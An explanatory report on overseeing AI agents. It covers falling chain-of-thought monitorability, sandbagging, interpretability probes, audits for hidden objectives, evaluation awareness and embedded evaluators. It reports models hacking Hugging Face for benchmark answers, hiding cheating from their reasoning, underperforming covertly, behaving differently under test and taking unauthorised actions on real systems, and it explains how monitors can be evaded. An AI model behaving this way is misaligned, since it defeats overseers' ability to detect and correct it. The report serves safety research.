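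Developers report the same trend. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a call with reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

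The decline has limits. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said the monitors the company uses, which read both reasoning and actions, still work reliably on Astra. OpenAI also found no sign that the model could disguise reasoning it needed for a task. When agents tried to tamper with their own records, their reasoning stayed transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had altered it. Readable reasoning has also helped investigators after incidents. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark, investigators relied heavily on its chain of thought to understand why, according to Ryan Greenblatt, who was involved in the investigation.

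AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and expects that monitors may reliably detect fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new evidence that its models are aligned, but it has not said where the limit is. Outsiders may learn more in Europe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns the position paper's request to measure and report monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

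### Is the decline a side effect of capability?

Developers can do more about the decline if particular training choices cause it than if greater capability does. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to capability. Pachocki's reasons are that better pre-training lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and tools, which developers do have to supervise.

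Mowshowitz doubts this explains everything, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design in which text passes through some of the network's layers more than once. In the simplified network with 100 layers, two passes would allow 200 steps between written tokens instead of 100. After press reports caused alarm, Pachocki said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI says the design contributed little to the drop. More passes would be far more damaging, and competitors might adopt them if doing so improves performance.

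OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives some support to both sides. The researchers studied two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Models that predict text better were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, as were models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call these proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. Developers can avoid an architecture or filter their data, but they are unlikely to give up better text prediction, which is the aim of pre-training.

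### Training models to be readable

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that makes a difference to the model's output. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. An output's reward is

log(P(output given its own reasoning) / average P(output given each chain of thought))

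divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains of thought, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the reward before dividing is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, since a monitor would learn nothing about the output by reading the reasoning.

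This reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't directly train the model to fool one. The model could still raise its reward by inventing a private code in which harmless words stand for particular outputs, so the researchers penalise it for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. They also concentrate the training on the least informative reasoning, because the average can be good even when the worst cases remain opaque.

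The researchers tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately damaged. They had trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pass visible coding tests while keeping its cheating out of its reasoning. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write longer reasoning raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so length did not explain the improvement.

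Another model had learned to shorten its reasoning to save computing power. The researchers scored its text on two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Legibility is whether a person can understand the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning behind the answer. The training recovered 56% of the lost quality and kept 80% of the savings on difficult science questions. It recovered only 24% of the lost quality on competition mathematics.

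These results show that some of the damage can be reversed, at least in models much smaller than Astra. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the small model's cheating. Anwar and colleagues also say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

### Covert underperformance

Monitors look for things a model did, so they may not notice when it does less than it could. In September OpenAI tested whether Astra could avoid detection when told to underperform. OpenAI concluded in the system card that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

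An agent might also underperform on only some kinds of work. Suppose, for example, that an AI company gives its agent coding tasks for safety research, and the agent quietly abandons solutions that would have worked. It completes 10% of the tasks, but would have completed 16% if the company had described the same work as improving AI capabilities.

When an agent quietly does poor work, researchers may conclude that a promising safety method has failed and drop it. An open refusal would do less damage, because they would know the agent had not done the work.

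A reviewer reading a single attempt would have trouble noticing this, because the agent in the example fails most of the tasks under either description. If the tasks were independent, researchers would need about 490 tasks under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 16% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They would also have to suspect in advance that the stated purpose of the work mattered.

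## Can looking inside the network or testing it before release fill the gap?

When an agent quietly does poor work, its actions may give a monitor little sign of the problem, and its written reasoning may contain none. Researchers can also examine the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, or test the model under controlled conditions before anyone relies on it.

### What makes a network hard to read

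Anyone who has a model's parameters can record every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled. Many of them come from neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total to get a single number, its activation. In a language model, the neuron then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running record that later layers use.

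Researchers have repeatedly found neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, so we can't assume that one neuron stands for refunds and another for fraud. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron is part of several such patterns.

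Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 0 |
| Gift card | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fraud | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's numbers and adds the results. If the text is about a gift card, this gives 1 for gift cards and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so the network gets the right answer by ignoring negative results. But a person looking only at neuron 1 would see −0.5 whether the text was about gift cards or fraud. If two concepts occur together, each scores only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for concepts that rarely coincide.

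If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to untangle the network's activity before they can study it. They often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe that activity as a few active "features" from a much longer list. The second network also makes mistakes, which people have to look for.

### Probes and rare behaviour

A probe avoids most of this work because it looks for only one property. To train a probe for deception, a developer collects answers labelled honest or deceptive and records the network's activity at one layer as it produces each answer. If h is that list of numbers, the probe estimates the probability of deception as

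σ(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number, b is a constant and σ is the function that reward models use. Gradient descent adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the network itself alone. With just two numbers, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 1) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the probability is 73%. A real probe has thousands of weights. The developer then chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alert.

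Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples and tested them on cases where a Llama model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

Part of the reason is that when deception is rare, even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose the online shop's agent writes 10,000 bug reports, and 10 of them deliberately hide the cause of the bug. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive reports and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would raise about 110 alerts, of which 9 or 10 would be real. If deception were a hundred times rarer, only about one alert in a thousand would be real.

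The probe can still be worth using. It works from numbers the network has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra computation, and reading 110 reports is much easier than reading 10,000. However, a reviewer who opens a flagged report may be unable to tell whether the agent deceived anyone. The probe supplies only a probability, whereas a critic that points to a bug can supply an input that triggers it.

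Another weakness is that probes need known examples of deception, which researchers usually get by telling the model to deceive. A probe trained on such examples may partly detect role play. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, also warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. One simple test is to run the same method on an untrained network and check whether it appears to detect deception there too.

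### Are neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped establish the superposition account, now disputes it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) revisits InceptionV1, the image model behind the best-known examples. Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both.

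Cammarata also examined language models, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The essay attributes most apparent mixtures of jobs to the gradual growth of one job. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

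Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and people could reasonably count that as one job or several.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The passages that did not activate it were random text, though, which is easier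 to rule out than text on nearly the same subject.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Their claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron can still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An overseer who saw it activate would need the context to know which John was involved.

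Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do. That weakens the case for training a sparse autoencoder before inspecting a model, but a description that uses a small share of a model's neurons can still be enormous. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to look at the neurons the largest model needed for a single token.

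AI agents would therefore have to do most of the reading, and people would have to judge whether the agents' summaries were right. Other researchers doubt that the field is close to this. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to companies' unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some of them do.

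Examining neurons is more useful to an overseer if it reveals problems that other methods miss. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were more promising for finding changes in a model, and methods that compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The paper also found that most of the methods it tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An ordinary test would have missed this, because the model gives the same wrong answers either way.

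### Searching for a planted flaw

In a blind audit, one group gives a model a flaw and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. This is a stricter test of a method than checking whether it can confirm a flaw its inventors already know about.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used invented documents to teach a model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned something like a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its parameters and training data found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read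 its answers, did not find it.

With only one failure, we can't tell whether the team's access or its skill made the difference. The successful teams also had an unusual advantage, because the training data contained documents about the errors the model exploited. If a model came to seek reward by accident, after millions of scored attempts at coding tasks, its training data would contain no documents describing that aim.

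*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a harder game that AISI ran in December 2025. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team could study the models' answers, read their internal activity and train them further, but it could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Probes, which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity, were more promising, but the first team had trained models to behave in ways that misled simple probes.

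Further training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been. That may not matter to a developer who only needs to know what a model can do, and the researchers recommended this kind of training before tests. It helps less with open-ended tasks such as safety research, where there may be no correct demonstration to train on.

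### What a short test can show

Before a release, developers and outside evaluators usually ask whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as break into a network or speed up AI research, and whether it would try. A model that fails a fair test of a dangerous ability is safe in that respect for now, whatever its aims, so tests of ability can make up for weak evidence about motives.

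Testing can fill the gap only if the tests are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

Testers also have little time. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. Its summary covers the model's likely effect on AI research and does not try to assess the model's alignment. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

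Outside tests have also tended to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking the finished model could not have caught failures like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor during that time. Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which questioning the model cannot reveal.

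### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens tests of behaviour most. If the shop's agent cuts corners on 20% of tasks in real use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, the shop will measure a rate of 2%. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 2% rather than 20%.

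Models have been fairly good at recognising tests for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models records from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this, but a model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it.

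In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce measured behaviour more directly by giving frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), reports that models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, to people who appeared to be AI company employees, though the effects were small on average. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. A low rate of models mentioning a test is therefore poor evidence that they haven't noticed it.

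A model can also treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. These cases show that a model's beliefs about being tested can cause harm as well as distort test results, though they don't show that Claude would attack systems it knew to be real.

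Misconfiguration doesn't explain every such case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a security test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests, which protects the public but makes the tests less like real use.

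Developers have tried to make tests more realistic by building them from real use. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, published in December 2025, OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Since the conversation is real, little in it suggests a test. This works less well for agents, because a test has to imitate the files, websites and tools that respond to each action, which gives the agent many chances to notice something artificial.

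Another approach is to interfere with the model's ability to recognise artificial situations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers found internal patterns associated with this recognition and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This is one of the clearest cases of internal inspection and testing complementing each other, but the researchers had to find the right patterns, and suppressing them may have changed the model in other ways.

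Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, would instead sample the model's behavior in real use, when nothing indicates that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate problems. His objection has merit for serious, rare harms, since a sample will probably contain no examples of them. For common faults, such as cutting corners on bug reports, sampling real use avoids the problem of models behaving differently when tested.

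### METR's view of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines many of these kinds of evidence in a single argument. It claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and that internal safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the company were wrong. Its listed limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

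METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

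The reason for the agreement matters more than the rating, because limited capability justifies confidence today but will stop doing so as models improve, and they are improving quickly. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

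Experience with released models provides some further reassurance. In its March review of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A model that a company uses only internally has no such record, and the August risk report also covered one such model.

The October review also drew on narrow evidence, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

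### Evaluators inside the companies

Since then, some evaluators have gained much more access. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It cannot veto the team's findings, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026 with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show:

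| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
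| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

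OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot program as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily.

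Apollo's part of the pilot sets out four claims to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the company would be able to detect it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. A year of records without an attempt is weak evidence if the monitors could not have recognised one, so it would be better for Apollo to test detection first. The first claim is unusual because it concerns the cause of misbehaviour. Even if the finished model now passes every test, an evaluator can look for training tasks that rewarded it for evading a check. To do this, the evaluator needs access to training records, which outsiders have rarely had.

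Redaction limits what outside assessors can publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's November assessment of the company, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had been unable to discuss. Readers therefore know which important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about it. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside OpenAI's management will see what the public can't.

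### Can evaluators keep up?

Critics doubt that evaluators can keep up with the systems even with good access. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. He also thinks that even a million documents are useless unless auditors can talk to the people who wrote them. But working alongside those people makes it harder to criticise them, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

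Anthropic says deep access should narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. That removes one motive for leniency, though friendships in the office may still make evaluators lenient. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would let another team confirm a result, but models may learn to recognise a test that evaluators use repeatedly.

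Access helps less with the volume of material. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Six evaluators, each reading six hours a day at ten minutes a transcript, would finish about 18,000 in four months, or 0.2% of those flagged. They will have to rely on AI models for most of the reading, and the most capable models available to them may be the ones they are assessing.
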